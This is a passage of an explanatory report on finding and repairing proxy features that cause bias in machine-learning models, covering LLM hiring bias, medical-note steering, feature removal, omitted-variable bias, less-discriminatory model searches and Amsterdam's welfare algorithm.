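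The researchers compared ten of these models with versions from before that training. The training had increased the advantages for women and Black candidates roughly fivefold. But the weight on qualifications also rose, by 235% to 352%, because the earlier versions barely responded to anything in the application. Much of the increase in the advantages may therefore come from the models becoming more responsive in general. Inside one model, the training had shifted the effects of race and gender towards hiring and the effect of disability slightly against it.

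The direction of the bias can also depend on the wording of the job advert. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language led models to favour non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit had the opposite effect. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, removed all diversity-related phrases from a company's description and found the gaps stayed about the same.

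### When erasure does little or removes too much

Bias has been harder to correct when models read medical notes than when they read résumés. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's activations into thousands of features, each active only occasionally. They looked in two Gemma 2 models for the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note was about a Black patient. It responded to phrases such as "African American", but also to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and prison.

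The researchers then steered the models by strengthening this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of patients judged to be at risk rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' explanations mentioned race as a reason. This kind of steering shows what strengthening a feature can do, but not how much the feature affects ordinary decisions.

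Erasing the feature helped with a simple task. When the researchers asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black. Telling the model to avoid stereotypes reduced the share to 64%, and erasing the feature reduced it to 46%. But when the models judged real patient notes or decided who should receive pain relief, erasing several race-related features changed how strongly they leaned towards yes or no by less than 3%. Telling the models to ignore race reduced the racial difference in four of five such tests.

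This is the reverse of what Karvonen and Marks found, where instructions failed and editing the activations worked. The results could differ because Karvonen and Marks moved the activations along a whole direction in every layer, while Ahsan and Wallace switched off at most nine features, in one layer or in five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest another explanation, that in complex notes information about race may be spread out and mixed with medical information. In that case, removing all the information about race would also remove facts that a doctor needs.

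Stronger erasure seems to make other information harder to recover too. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways of switching the gender encoded in Llama 2's activations. Before any change, a new probe could identify the original gender 78% of the time. After three common methods, it could do so 89% to 99% of the time, even though the model's output had usually switched. A stronger method lowered that figure to 63%, but a probe's accuracy at identifying the person's profession also fell, from 56.2% to 49.5%.

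## What happens when a flagged feature is simply removed?

The simplest response to a flagged feature is to delete it and retrain the model. Sharma writes that lenders typically do this with proxies. The invented lender's model used only account history, so removing it gives every applicant the same predicted chance of repaying, 82%. The lender can then only approve everyone or no one.

Approving everyone closes the gap in approvals. It also adds 350 loans, of which 240 are repaid and 110 default, so the repayment rate among approved borrowers falls from 89% to 82%. Nearly all of that drop comes from group A, where the rate falls from 90% to 82.5%. Group B's rate stays at 80% because account history never predicted repayment in that group.

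The lender might not approve everyone. Suppose each repaid loan earns one unit of profit and each default costs three. Lending only to people with a long history earns 370 units, and lending to everyone earns 280. If a default costs five units instead, lending only to people with a long history earns 230 and lending to everyone loses 80, so a lender without account history would do best to stop lending. Both groups would then have an approval rate of zero, and the 160 good payers in group B would be no better off.

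Most lenders have many other features, so deleting one rarely has such a drastic effect. The result depends on how well the remaining features can replace it.

### Evidence that removal helps

The best evidence for removal comes from experiments in which Ceccon and colleagues changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets, and ran each experiment ten times.

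The table adds six comparisons to the two given earlier. The gap is the difference between the groups in how often the model correctly identified people with a favourable label. For the medical images, a favourable label means having a condition, since a diagnosis leads to care.

| Data and groups | AUC for predicting the group | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% of labels changed | Gap with all changed |
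|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 0.998 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| Adult, married and unmarried people | 0.99 | 36 points | 43 points | 63 points |
| Crime in US communities, by ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 points | 39 points | 67 points |
| Skin images, light and dark skin | 0.89 | 9 points | 16 points | 28 points |
| German credit, over 25 and younger | 0.79 | 7 points | 10 points | 25 points |
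| COMPAS, White and Black defendants | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |

The gap grew most where the features predicted the group almost perfectly. The researchers deleted the strongest proxies one by one until the remaining features predicted the group no better than guessing. As they did this, the same label errors did less damage, so the proxies seem to be responsible.

Deleting only the strongest proxy, without adding any label errors, greatly reduced the disparity between married and unmarried people in the Adult data. It made hardly any difference in Folktables, where the features reveal much less about race.

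A model can still do a lot of harm when the gap between groups is smaller. In the COMPAS data, the favourable label means that a defendant did not reoffend. When the researchers changed all the favourable labels for Black defendants to unfavourable ones, the share of non-reoffenders whom the model correctly identified fell from 68% to 7% among Black defendants and from 85% to 22% among White defendants. The model could not distinguish the groups well enough to confine the error to one. In the Adult data, where the model could distinguish women from men, the equivalent share fell from 53% to 5% for women and stayed at about 60% for men. Removing proxies from a model trained on biased labels may therefore spread the errors across both groups, so better labels are still needed.

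### Other features can replace the one removed

Suppose the invented lender also knows who holds an old credit card. 90% of people with a long account history have one, compared with 10% of people without, and holding the card gives no other information about repayment or group. If the lender deletes account history and approves cardholders instead, it accepts 70% of group A and 30% of group B. Most of the disparity remains, with the adverse impact ratio rising only from 0.33 to 0.43, and repayment among approved borrowers falls from 89% to 88%.

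The same can happen when developers remove the protected attribute itself. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) compared models trained on the Adult data with and without the sex column. Accuracy and the disparity between men and women barely changed, probably because the models could infer sex from other columns.

A developer could respond by removing the substitutes as well. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024), in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management*, did this with software that tells police where to patrol. Two of the five researchers worked for the company that sells it. Their procedure was as follows:

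1. Measure how much each feature contributes to the predictions and how strongly it correlates with the racial make-up of an area.
2. Delete features with a medium or high correlation that contribute little, in case they become important later.
3. Delete features whose combination of importance and correlation exceeds a chosen limit.
4. Retrain the model and repeat the third step until no feature exceeds the limit or accuracy falls too far.

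The features most often deleted for their correlation alone were the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median income. After each round of deletions, related features often became much more important, which pushed them over the limit too. In models for four police agencies, AUC did not change significantly.

That result is reassuring about accuracy but provides little evidence about fairness. If the remaining features can replace the deleted ones this well, they may also carry much of the same information about race, even if none of them correlates strongly with race individually. The developers would need to measure how well the remaining features together predict an area's racial make-up, and check whether patrols became more evenly distributed.

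### Recent evidence from mortgages

In *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, Atif and Giudici (2026) removed features one at a time from four models that predicted whether lenders would deny a mortgage. They used 446,902 applications from New York State in 2017 and left race out of every model. After each removal, they retrained the model and compared the size of its prediction errors for the majority and minority racial groups. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after every removal they reported.

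Removing the purpose of the loan had the largest effect. It raised the researchers' fairness score for all four models, which they describe as an improvement, and reduced AUC by 0.05 to 0.08. But the table shows a second measure, which grows as the two groups' errors become more different, and it suggests that fairness got worse.

| Model | All features | Without loan purpose | Without the neighbourhood's minority population |
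|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79 | 137 | 64 |
| Random forest | 19 | 41 | 13 |
| Gradient boosting | 73 | 94 | 68 |
| Neural network | 70 | 90 | 72 |

The second measure seems more trustworthy here. Atif and Giudici ran a simulation in which 90% of people belonged to the majority, and deliberately made predictions less reliable for the minority. The fairness score rose for every model, while a test based on the second measure detected the problem. The mortgage data are about as unbalanced, with 91% of applicants in the majority, so removing loan purpose may have made the models less accurate and less fair.

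Removing the feature for the neighbourhood's minority population, a much more obvious proxy for race, changed AUC by less than 0.003 and reduced the difference between the groups' errors in three of the four models. This is modest evidence for removing a proxy that adds little to the predictions. But the models predict lenders' decisions, so the results do not show how either removal would affect a model that predicts repayment.

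Atif and Giudici also summarise *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022), which found that removing a variable and retraining did not necessarily restore fairness and could substantially reduce accuracy. Correlated variables were part of the reason.

### How the remaining features absorb the weight

When a model loses a feature that helped predict the outcome, some of that feature's weight shifts to correlated features. Statisticians call this problem omitted-variable bias.

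The effect is easy to derive for a linear model. Suppose the outcome is

y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e,

where x is a feature the model keeps, s is one it loses, and e is noise unrelated to either. Part of s can be predicted from x:

s = c + δx + r, with δ = Cov(x, s) / Var(x).

Here r is the part of s that is uncorrelated with x. Substituting this into the first equation gives

y = (b₀ + βc) + (b₁ + βδ)x + (e + βr).

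A regression that uses only x will therefore give it a weight of b₁ + βδ instead of b₁. Collecting more data does not remove the extra weight, βδ, which disappears only if s has no effect on the outcome or is uncorrelated with x.

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an example in which employers pay a base salary of 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, and pay immigrants 500 less. The data cover five immigrants, with an average of 4 years of education, and five natives, with an average of 6.6. A model trained without ethnicity learns the rule

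salary = 602 + 128 × education.

Each year of education now appears to be worth 128, because education partly indicates who is a native. The model's recommendations are too low for people with little education, most of whom are immigrants.

Žliobaitė concludes that dropping the protected attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. In this example, however, dropping it reduces the average gap between natives and immigrants from 760 in the recorded salaries to 333 in the recommendations. But a rule that paid everyone 100 per year of education would produce a gap of only 260. The remaining 73 is discrimination that the model has passed on through education.

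Žliobaitė's correction is to train the model with ethnicity included, then replace the ethnicity term with the same constant for everyone. Using the average of that term, −250, gives

salary = 750 + 100 × education.

This rule fits the recorded salaries slightly less well, with a typical error of 250 instead of 231, because those salaries include the penalty for immigrants. *Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (2018) calls its correction "train then mask". Grabowicz and colleagues extended the idea to more complex models by averaging each person's predictions over the possible values of the protected attribute.

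The same derivation applies when s is a flagged feature such as zip code. A lender could train with zip code and then assign every applicant the same one. This correction prevents other features from absorbing the flagged feature's weight, but it cannot fix a feature that was recorded badly or that predicts the outcome in only one group. It also works only if the model has correctly separated the effects of the two features, which is difficult when they are closely correlated.

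Removing a useful feature can create a proxy where there was none. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a feature that is relevant to the outcome and more common among women, such as public service. A model trained without that feature may instead give weight to other details that differ between men and women. Changing only the signs of an applicant's gender would then change the prediction, even if all the labels were correct. The paper notes that this effect is often indistinguishable from label bias in practice, so a developer could easily attribute it to the labels when deleting a feature caused it.

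### Who bears the cost?

Removing a flagged feature often reduces a model's average performance only slightly. When Sharma removed education from a model that predicted income in California, AUC fell from 0.896 to 0.887. In simulations with 20 other features, removing a proxy lowered AUC by 0.04 to 0.05 if it strongly predicted the outcome, but only by about 0.01 or less if it was a weak predictor. These averages do not show whether performance falls much more for some groups than for others.

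Khani and Liang (2020) found that removing a spurious feature can reduce a model's accuracy and affect some groups more than others (*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*). They define a spurious feature as one that adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features contain. Removing one can still change how a model generalizes to people unlike those in its training data.

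In one of their examples, the outcome is 2 times the sum of three features, z₁, z₂ and z₃. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The model is trained on data from only one person, for whom z₁ and s are 1, z₂ and z₃ are 0, and the outcome is 2. Many sets of weights fit this person perfectly, and the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. The table shows the total weight each feature receives, including its contribution through s.

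| Feature | True weight | With the spurious feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| z₃ | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing s makes predictions worse for a group whose members differ mainly in z₂, and better for one whose members differ mainly in z₃. A developer who looked only at how s relates to the outcome could not tell which group would get worse predictions.

Khani and Liang found similar effects in real data. They trained models on 1,000 celebrity photographs to predict who was wearing lipstick, with a label for earrings as the spurious feature.

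| People in the photographs | Share of the data | Accuracy with the earrings label | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |

The average fell by one point, but one group gained 26 points and another lost 11. The smallest group, on which the model had performed worst, gained the most. These are not demographic groups, but the same thing could happen to a minority whose records differ from everyone else's.

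The researchers also removed words such as "gay" and "black" from a model that detects toxic comments. The largest gap in accuracy between comments mentioning different identities fell from 70 to 28 points for toxic comments and from 20.5 to 1.8 points for harmless ones. For comments containing "gay", accuracy rose by 19 points on harmless comments but fell by 40 points on toxic ones, so people who discuss being gay would have fewer harmless comments wrongly flagged but would see more abuse.

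In a separate test with images of handwritten digits, removing the spurious feature had less effect as the training data grew. This suggests that these side effects matter most when developers have few records, as they often do for small groups.

### Equal results without group membership

After removing protected attributes, a developer may still want similar approval or hiring rates across groups. Some methods use group membership during training to equalise the rates, but don't give it to the finished model as an input. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) showed that such a model can equalise the rates by using irrelevant features that indicate the group.

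In one simulation, an employer had always hired on work experience alone. Women averaged 5 years of experience and men 11, and women usually had longer hair. A standard model ignored hair length, matched 96% of the employer's past decisions and hired women at 26% of the rate for men. A model trained to equalise hiring rates between men and women hired women at 105% of the men's rate, but it did so by favouring people with long hair, and its accuracy fell to 74%. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience, whom the employer would have hired, and accepted some long-haired men with too little experience.

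Lipton and colleagues proved that setting a separate cut-off for each group gives the highest accuracy for any given pair of hiring rates. It also keeps the candidates within each group in order of their predicted qualifications. But the employer would have to use group membership openly, which may be illegal. The loss of accuracy in the example comes partly from the target, since the past decisions reflected a real difference in experience. Reordering women by hair length is harder to defend, because it helps neither the employer nor the most experienced women.

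### When removal is likely to help

Removing a feature is most promising when the feature reveals a person's group, adds little to predictions within each group and has no close substitute. Removal is especially useful if the labels are biased and cannot be corrected. First names in Upstart's example could meet these conditions if the lender had no other way to infer age.

Removing a flagged feature will probably do little if close substitutes remain. A developer can check by training a second model to predict group membership from the lending model's features, before and after the deletion. If the second model's AUC barely changes, the remaining features still contain much the same information about group membership. A large fall is more encouraging, but the developer still has to retrain the lending model and compare its errors in each group.

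Removing a flagged feature is likely to do harm when the feature is a good predictor for at least one group. For instance, deleting family history from the colorectal cancer model would stop it from distorting predictions for Black participants but would discard a real warning sign for White participants. Similarly, when test developers dropped questions with large score gaps, their tests became less reliable.

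Deleting a feature can also widen the gap the deletion was meant to close. When the invented lender required a steady job as well as a long account history, the gap in approvals was 25 points. Steady jobs were more common in group B, so a reviewer could flag that feature. Removing it would double the gap to 50 points.

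## How can a model be rebuilt around a flagged feature?

A developer who doesn't want to delete a flagged feature can change its values, measure it better, add another feature, give it a different weight in each group, or train many models and pick one with a smaller disparity. The right choice depends on what is wrong with the feature. For example, a method that hides group membership won't help the invented lender, whose account history feature doesn't predict repayment in group B.

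### Changing the feature's values

The simplest change is to make a feature less detailed. Sharma gives the example of length of credit history, which can reveal age. A lender could record every history longer than ten years as ten years. The feature would then no longer separate 70-year-olds from 40-year-olds, but it would still show who had just started borrowing. It would also still point to the youngest applicants, since their histories are short.

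Sharma's feature adjuster is a more general version of this idea. It calculates a separate correction for each person from that person's other features, and the lending model receives

adjusted feature = original feature + correction.

To train the adjuster, the developer needs to know people's groups. A program searches for corrections that make the following total as small as possible:

(highest group share in any region)² + λ × (average squared correction).

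The first part comes from Sharma's proxy test. The second part keeps the corrections small so that the feature stays informative, and the developer sets the balance between the two with λ. During training, Sharma smooths the test by counting each person partly towards several nearby regions. Without this smoothing, the test often wouldn't show whether a slight change in a correction had helped. The adjuster requires data on people's groups only during training.

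Sharma tested two adjusters, a neural network and a set of decision trees, on simulated data with a flagged feature and 20 others. The adjusters reduced the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every feature previously counted as a proxy then passed the test. The table shows the three proxies in the version of the simulation where they strongly predicted the outcome. The group made up 20% of the population.

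| Highest group share before | After (network, trees) | AUC lost by removing the feature | Share of that AUC kept (network, trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 45%, 24% | 0.051 | 88%, 85% |
| 89% | 45%, 28% | 0.042 | 81%, 90% |
| 95% | 40%, 27% | 0.044 | 68%, 79% |

When the same proxies were weak predictors, there was little AUC to preserve, and the share kept ranged from 39% to 137%. That range mostly reflects chance, because each figure is the median of only three runs.

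Sharma also tried the method on California census records, where education had counted as a proxy for the category "some other race". The table compares the neural network's results with those from adding random noise to education.

| Version of education | Highest group share | AUC gained over removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
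| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Moderate noise | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Heavy noise | 19.5% | −0.0003 |

The adjuster clearly beats noise, which hides group membership only by also destroying the feature's other information. But the benefit is small in absolute terms, because the original education feature added only about 0.01 to AUC.

More seriously, the lending model may be able to undo the correction. Suppose the adjuster subtracts ten years from the credit history of everyone who receives a pension. If the lending model's inputs also include who receives a pension, it can learn to add the ten years back. The same is true of any correction calculated from the lending model's inputs. The adjusted feature reveals less about group membership by itself, but all the features together reveal exactly as much as before. This may partly explain why so much predictive power survives.

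Sharma's experiments measured proxy capacity and AUC, neither of which shows whether decisions became more equal. Sharma also doesn't claim that an adjusted feature satisfies discrimination law.

### Measuring the feature better

Sometimes a lender has good reason to use a feature but measures it badly. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) gives the example of gross income, which can disadvantage older applicants because more of their income may be tax-free. A retired person with $30,000 of untaxed income has as much to spend as a worker who earns $36,000 and pays $6,000 in tax, but gross income makes the worker look better off. A lender can correct this by comparing income after tax.

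Better measurement could also solve the invented lender's problem if incomplete records are causing it. Suppose that 100 of the 150 people in group B recorded as lacking a long account history actually have long histories at foreign banks, and 90 of those 100 repaid. Of the 50 who do lack a long history, 30 repaid. The table shows how group B's repayment rates would change if the lender obtained the foreign records.

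| Group B | Long history | No long history |
|---|---|---|
| Original records | 40 of 50 repaid (80%) | 120 of 150 repaid (80%) |
| With foreign records | 130 of 150 repaid (87%) | 30 of 50 repaid (60%) |

Account history would now predict repayment in both groups, and a lender that approved everyone with a long history would accept 75% of each group. But if group B's histories were already complete, the lender would pay for the foreign records and learn nothing new. It could check cheaply whether the histories are incomplete by first collecting the foreign records for a small sample of applicants.

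### Adding a feature that works in every group

If the records are accurate and account history doesn't predict repayment in group B, the lender needs other information. Suppose it can find out whether people paid their rent on time. In group A, 90% of the 600 people with a good rent record repaid their loans, as did 60% of the other 200. In group B, 90% of the 150 people with a good rent record repaid, as did 50% of the other 50. The table compares approving people based on account history with approving them based on rent record. As before, each repaid loan earns one unit of profit and each default costs three.

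| | Account history | Rent record |
|---|---|---|
| Group A approved | 75% | 75% |
| Group B approved | 25% | 75% |
| Good payers approved in group A | 82% | 82% |
| Good payers approved in group B | 25% | 84% |
| Repayment among approved borrowers | 89% | 90% |
| Profit | 370 | 450 |

The new rule is fairer to group B and better for the lender, because the old rule turned away good customers. But the lender has to replace the account history requirement rather than add a second one. If it approved only people with both a long account history and a good rent record, it could accept at most 25% of group B.

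Real features may not work this well, as Blattner and Nelson found with payday-loan data. Rent records are also missing for people who own their homes or live with relatives. If one group has more of these people, the new feature could create a new disparity, so it needs the same tests as the old one.

### Letting the weight vary by group

A developer can also keep the feature and let the model use it differently for each group, as Zink and colleagues did with family history of colorectal cancer. Such a model for the invented lender would predict a 90% chance of repayment for people in group A with a long history, 60% for people in group A without one, and 80% for everyone in group B.

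With the same profits and losses, a loan is worth making if the chance of repayment is above 75%. The lender would approve everyone in group B and the people in group A who have a long history, and its profit would rise from 370 to 400. But the model still doesn't separate good payers from bad ones within group B. If a default cost five units instead of three, the break-even point would be 83%, and the lender would refuse everyone in group B.

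The larger obstacle in lending is US law, which Tenev notes forbids mortgage lenders from letting approval depend on race or ethnicity. Tenev compared ways to use group membership in training but not in decisions. One is the averaging method from the previous section. Another, which Tenev introduced, runs the model on the applicant as a member of each group in turn and uses the most favourable prediction. The table applies the different methods to the invented lender.

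| Method | Predicted repayment, long history | Predicted repayment, no long history | Who gets a loan | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 89% | 69% | People with a long history | 370 |
| Different weights for each group | 90% in A, 80% in B | 60% in A, 80% in B | Group A with a long history, all of group B | 400 |
| Average over groups | 88% | 64% | People with a long history | 370 |
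| Most favourable prediction | 90% | 80% | Everyone | 280 |

Averaging changes nothing here because group A is four times as large as group B and so dominates the average. Tenev proposed using the most favourable prediction partly to deal with this problem, but in this example it also approves 200 people in group A who repay only 60% of the time. In Tenev's tests on mortgage decisions with artificial bias added, the methods could recover some of the original decisions. How well they did depended on whether the bias worked directly through ethnicity or through a proxy.

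Where the law allows it, adjusting a finished model's outputs for each group may be the strongest option. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compared this older technique with later fairness methods in thousands of tests on tabular data and found that none offered a better combination of accuracy and equal error rates. The technique usually requires the organisation to know each person's group when it makes a decision about them.

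### Searching many models

Two models can be equally accurate and still approve different people. Small changes to training, such as a different random starting point or a slightly different data sample, can change how many people from each group a model approves. A developer can therefore train many models, discard those that are not accurate enough, and choose the one with the smallest disparity between groups. The chosen model is a less discriminatory alternative if it serves the same purpose about as well as the original.

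In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple version of this search on the Adult data and on German credit records. They trained 100 models of the same type, chose the one with the smallest gap in acceptance rates between groups on one set of data, and measured its gap on another. They repeated the search 2,000 times. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100.

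| Data and type of model | Average change in the gap | How often the chosen model was also the best on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | −4.5 points | 73% |
| Adult, logistic regression | −1.7 points | 64% |
| Adult, random forest | −1.0 points | 37% |
| German credit, decision tree | −0.2 points | 1% |
| German credit, logistic regression | −1.4 points | 2% |
| German credit, random forest | −0.6 points | 1% |

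The search reliably reduced the gap in the Adult data. It also made the random forest slightly more useful, but the logistic regression slightly less useful. None of the changes in the German data was statistically significant. Picking one of the 100 models at random would find the best one 1% of the time, so the search did little better than guessing. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and the gap was small to begin with.

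Laufer and colleagues proved that reducing disparity must lower accuracy only when a model is already extremely accurate. A perfect model for the invented lender would accept all the good payers, who make up 82.5% of group A and 80% of group B. To equalise these rates, it would have to refuse 20 of the 820 good payers. Any realistic model makes far more mistakes than that, so a rule with equal acceptance rates and the same overall performance exists in principle. The lender may still be unable to find that rule with the features it has. If it had only account history, retraining would never help it identify the good payers in group B.

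Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computation, although a developer with full information about the population could get very close efficiently. In practice, a developer needs to know when to stop training new models. After 60 random models, the chance that the next one will be the best so far is 1 in 61. If the smallest gap so far is 5 points, training another model will reduce it by at most about 0.08 points on average, even if every new best model closes the gap completely.

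*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) turns this reasoning into a stopping rule. The developer first sets a value on reducing the disparity and a cost for each new model. After every model, the method calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of training another, and the developer stops when that limit falls below the cost. The calculation remains valid even if the developer checks the results along the way, so a company could show it to a court as evidence of a serious search.

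In tests on three public datasets, disparity often varied by about 20 percentage points between models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a point. The researchers trained about 4 million models for an estimated $165, so cost is not a good reason to skip the search with data of this size. However, they trained each model on at most 3,000 records. Lenders often have hundreds of thousands, which would make training more expensive and would probably make the models more alike, so a search would reduce disparity less.

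Developers can deliberately train a model to be fairer rather than rely on chance. Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* presents adversarial debiasing as the company's approach to finding less discriminatory alternatives. This method penalises a model during training when a second model can predict people's groups, as does one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments.

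Rebuilding a model also requires deciding how much accuracy to give up. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) reports that some financial institutions consider alternatives within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance. Others accept any difference small enough to be statistical noise, or any model that outperforms an earlier version of their system.

### Do the gains last?

Gillis and colleagues replaced random retraining with an exact search. Their program searches all linear models for the one with the smallest gap between groups in how often it refuses good payers. The new model must not refuse more good payers overall than the current model, or approve more people who would default. If no such model exists, the program can prove it, which random retraining cannot do. The proof covers only linear models and the data used.

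The researchers ran 18 audits, using three datasets, two types of current model and three scenarios, such as a lender tightening its standards. They found a less discriminatory model every time. On new data, the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18 audits. The table shows the results for logistic regression in the standard scenario. The groups are people with thin and thicker credit files in the FICO data, and men and women in the other datasets.

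| Data | Gap in the audit data, before and after | Gap in new data, before and after | Wrongly accepted in new data, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | 13.9 and 3.3 points | 10.2 and 2.3 points | 11.6% and 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3 and 0 points | 6.9 and 4.7 points | 34.4% and 62.3% |
| Income (Adult) | 0.9 and 0 points | 4.7 and 4.3 points | 1.2% and 1.1% |

The last column shows what share of the people who would default, or whose income was actually low, the model accepted. In the German data, the new model accepted nearly twice as many defaulters as the current model, so a lender could reasonably reject it. The fairness gains often lasted, but the promise that they would cost the lender nothing did not hold, because in all 12 audits of the two credit datasets the new model accepted a larger share of defaulters in new data than the current model did.

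A developer who tries enough models or data splits can also find a model that looks fair by luck. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, name this problem after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that happen to be statistically significant. They trained four types of model on Boston mortgage data, using software meant to reduce the gap in approvals between men and women, and divided the data into training and test sets in ten ways. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 points, compared with 9 to 11 points for the others, but its gap was only 6.7 points on its best split. A developer who reported only that split could present the type of model that was least fair on average as the fairest.

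Using a model in a new place can have a similar effect. When Black and colleagues trained models in one part of Boston and tested them in another, the gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points. Its accuracy improved from 82% to 92%, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have missed the problem. The gap grew for all four types of model, both in this experiment and in a second one with census income data.

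### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to rebuild a model with unusual care. Its Smart Check system scored applications for social assistance, and an employee further investigated those it flagged. According to algoritmes.overheid.nl, the Dutch government's register of algorithms, the model used 15 pieces of information and learned from past applications. Other authorities did much less testing. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to check whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

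Amsterdam consulted the Participatieraad, a citizens' advisory council, which objected to using algorithms on people's data without transparency or democratic control. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, reports that the developers used the council's feedback to remove potentially discriminatory variables. The city also revised the model after tests showed bias, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025).

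One change was reportedly to reweight the training data. In a common form of this, some past cases count more than others during training, so that every group appears to have the same rate of problems. Suppose caseworkers had investigated 40 of 100 migrants and 20 of 100 Dutch nationals. Counting each investigated migrant as 0.75 of a case and each investigated Dutch national as 1.5 cases would give each group 30 investigations. The other cases would get weights that keep each group's total at 100.

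The city then tried the model on real applications from April to August 2023. The pilot showed bias against some groups, including women, and the city abandoned the system. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* says the bias was first against migrants and men, and later against Dutch nationals and women. Pulitzer Center's summary says instead that some biases "remained", so the reversal is less certain than the bias against women.

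A reversal would be plausible because reweighting corrects for the groups and period in the training data, and it can overcorrect if new applicants differ from past ones. Balancing one characteristic, such as nationality, also doesn't guarantee balance on another, such as sex. And if the records of past investigations partly reflected caseworkers' own biases, removing variables would not have corrected the labels. Tests on past applications did not show that the model would be fair in use. The city found the problem by running a limited pilot and measuring bias again.

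### From flag to monitoring

A developer should choose a repair based on what the tests found. If the label is wrong, fixing it comes first, because a better label helped the health-cost algorithm more than changing its features probably would have.

| What the tests found | First repair to try |
|---|---|
| One group's records are incomplete or inaccurate | Measure the feature better |
| The records are sound, but the feature predicts the outcome in only some groups | Add a feature that works in the others |
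| The feature reveals group membership and adds little within groups | Remove it, then check for substitutes |
| The feature reveals group membership but predicts well in every group | Keep or adjust it, and search for a less discriminatory model |

The following sequence would have caught most of the failures described above:

1. **Set the targets first.** Before changing anything, measure the current model's approval rates and errors in each group. Write down which gap matters most and how much accuracy the organisation will give up to reduce it. Black and colleagues recommend registering such plans in advance and documenting every analysis, which makes it harder to choose a flattering measure later.
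2. **Set aside data for the final test.** Use the most recent records if possible, or records from another area, and don't look at them while building models.
3. **Build several candidates.** Include the current model and one that simply drops the feature, so that any more complicated repair has to beat both. Compare them across many splits of the remaining data, and use the average results instead of the best.
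4. **Test the winner once.** Check the gap between groups and the overall errors, since either can get worse in new data. Small groups may need more records. If the invented lender set aside a fifth of its data, it would have only about 32 good payers from group B. An estimate that the model accepts 84% of them could be wrong by about 13 points either way.
5. **Check groups that the repair did not target.** A model rebuilt to treat migrants fairly also needs testing by sex, age and combinations of these.
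6. **Run a limited pilot.** Let the model score real cases while staff continue to decide as before, then compare its recommendations across groups. This shows how the model handles current applicants before it can affect them.
7. **Keep measuring after launch.** A lender can compare approval rates every month, but it may take years to learn who repaid, and it never finds out about the people it refused. Approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off would provide some of that missing evidence, at the cost of some extra defaults.
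8. **Decide in advance when to stop.** Set a limit for each gap and name the person who can suspend the model if it is exceeded. Repeat the tests whenever the developers retrain the model, because the new version may rely on different features.

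## What do institutions do, and what do the rules allow?

American lenders have worked under laws against credit discrimination since the 1970s, so they have more experience of testing models for it than almost any other industry. Outsiders know little about how they do this, because regulators keep their examinations of lenders confidential. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in the work. By main role, 11 were engineers, 10 were vendors or other outside specialists, 7 were lawyers and 7 were regulators. They came from dozens of organisations, but none from a smaller lender or a state regulator, and some may have described their employers' practices too favourably. The interviews took place before the federal government changed its credit rules in April 2026.

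### How lenders review variables

Every participant who worked at a lender covered by these laws described a dedicated fair lending team. The team usually starts by rating each model's risk. It looks most closely at models that directly affect customers, such as those used to approve loans or set prices.

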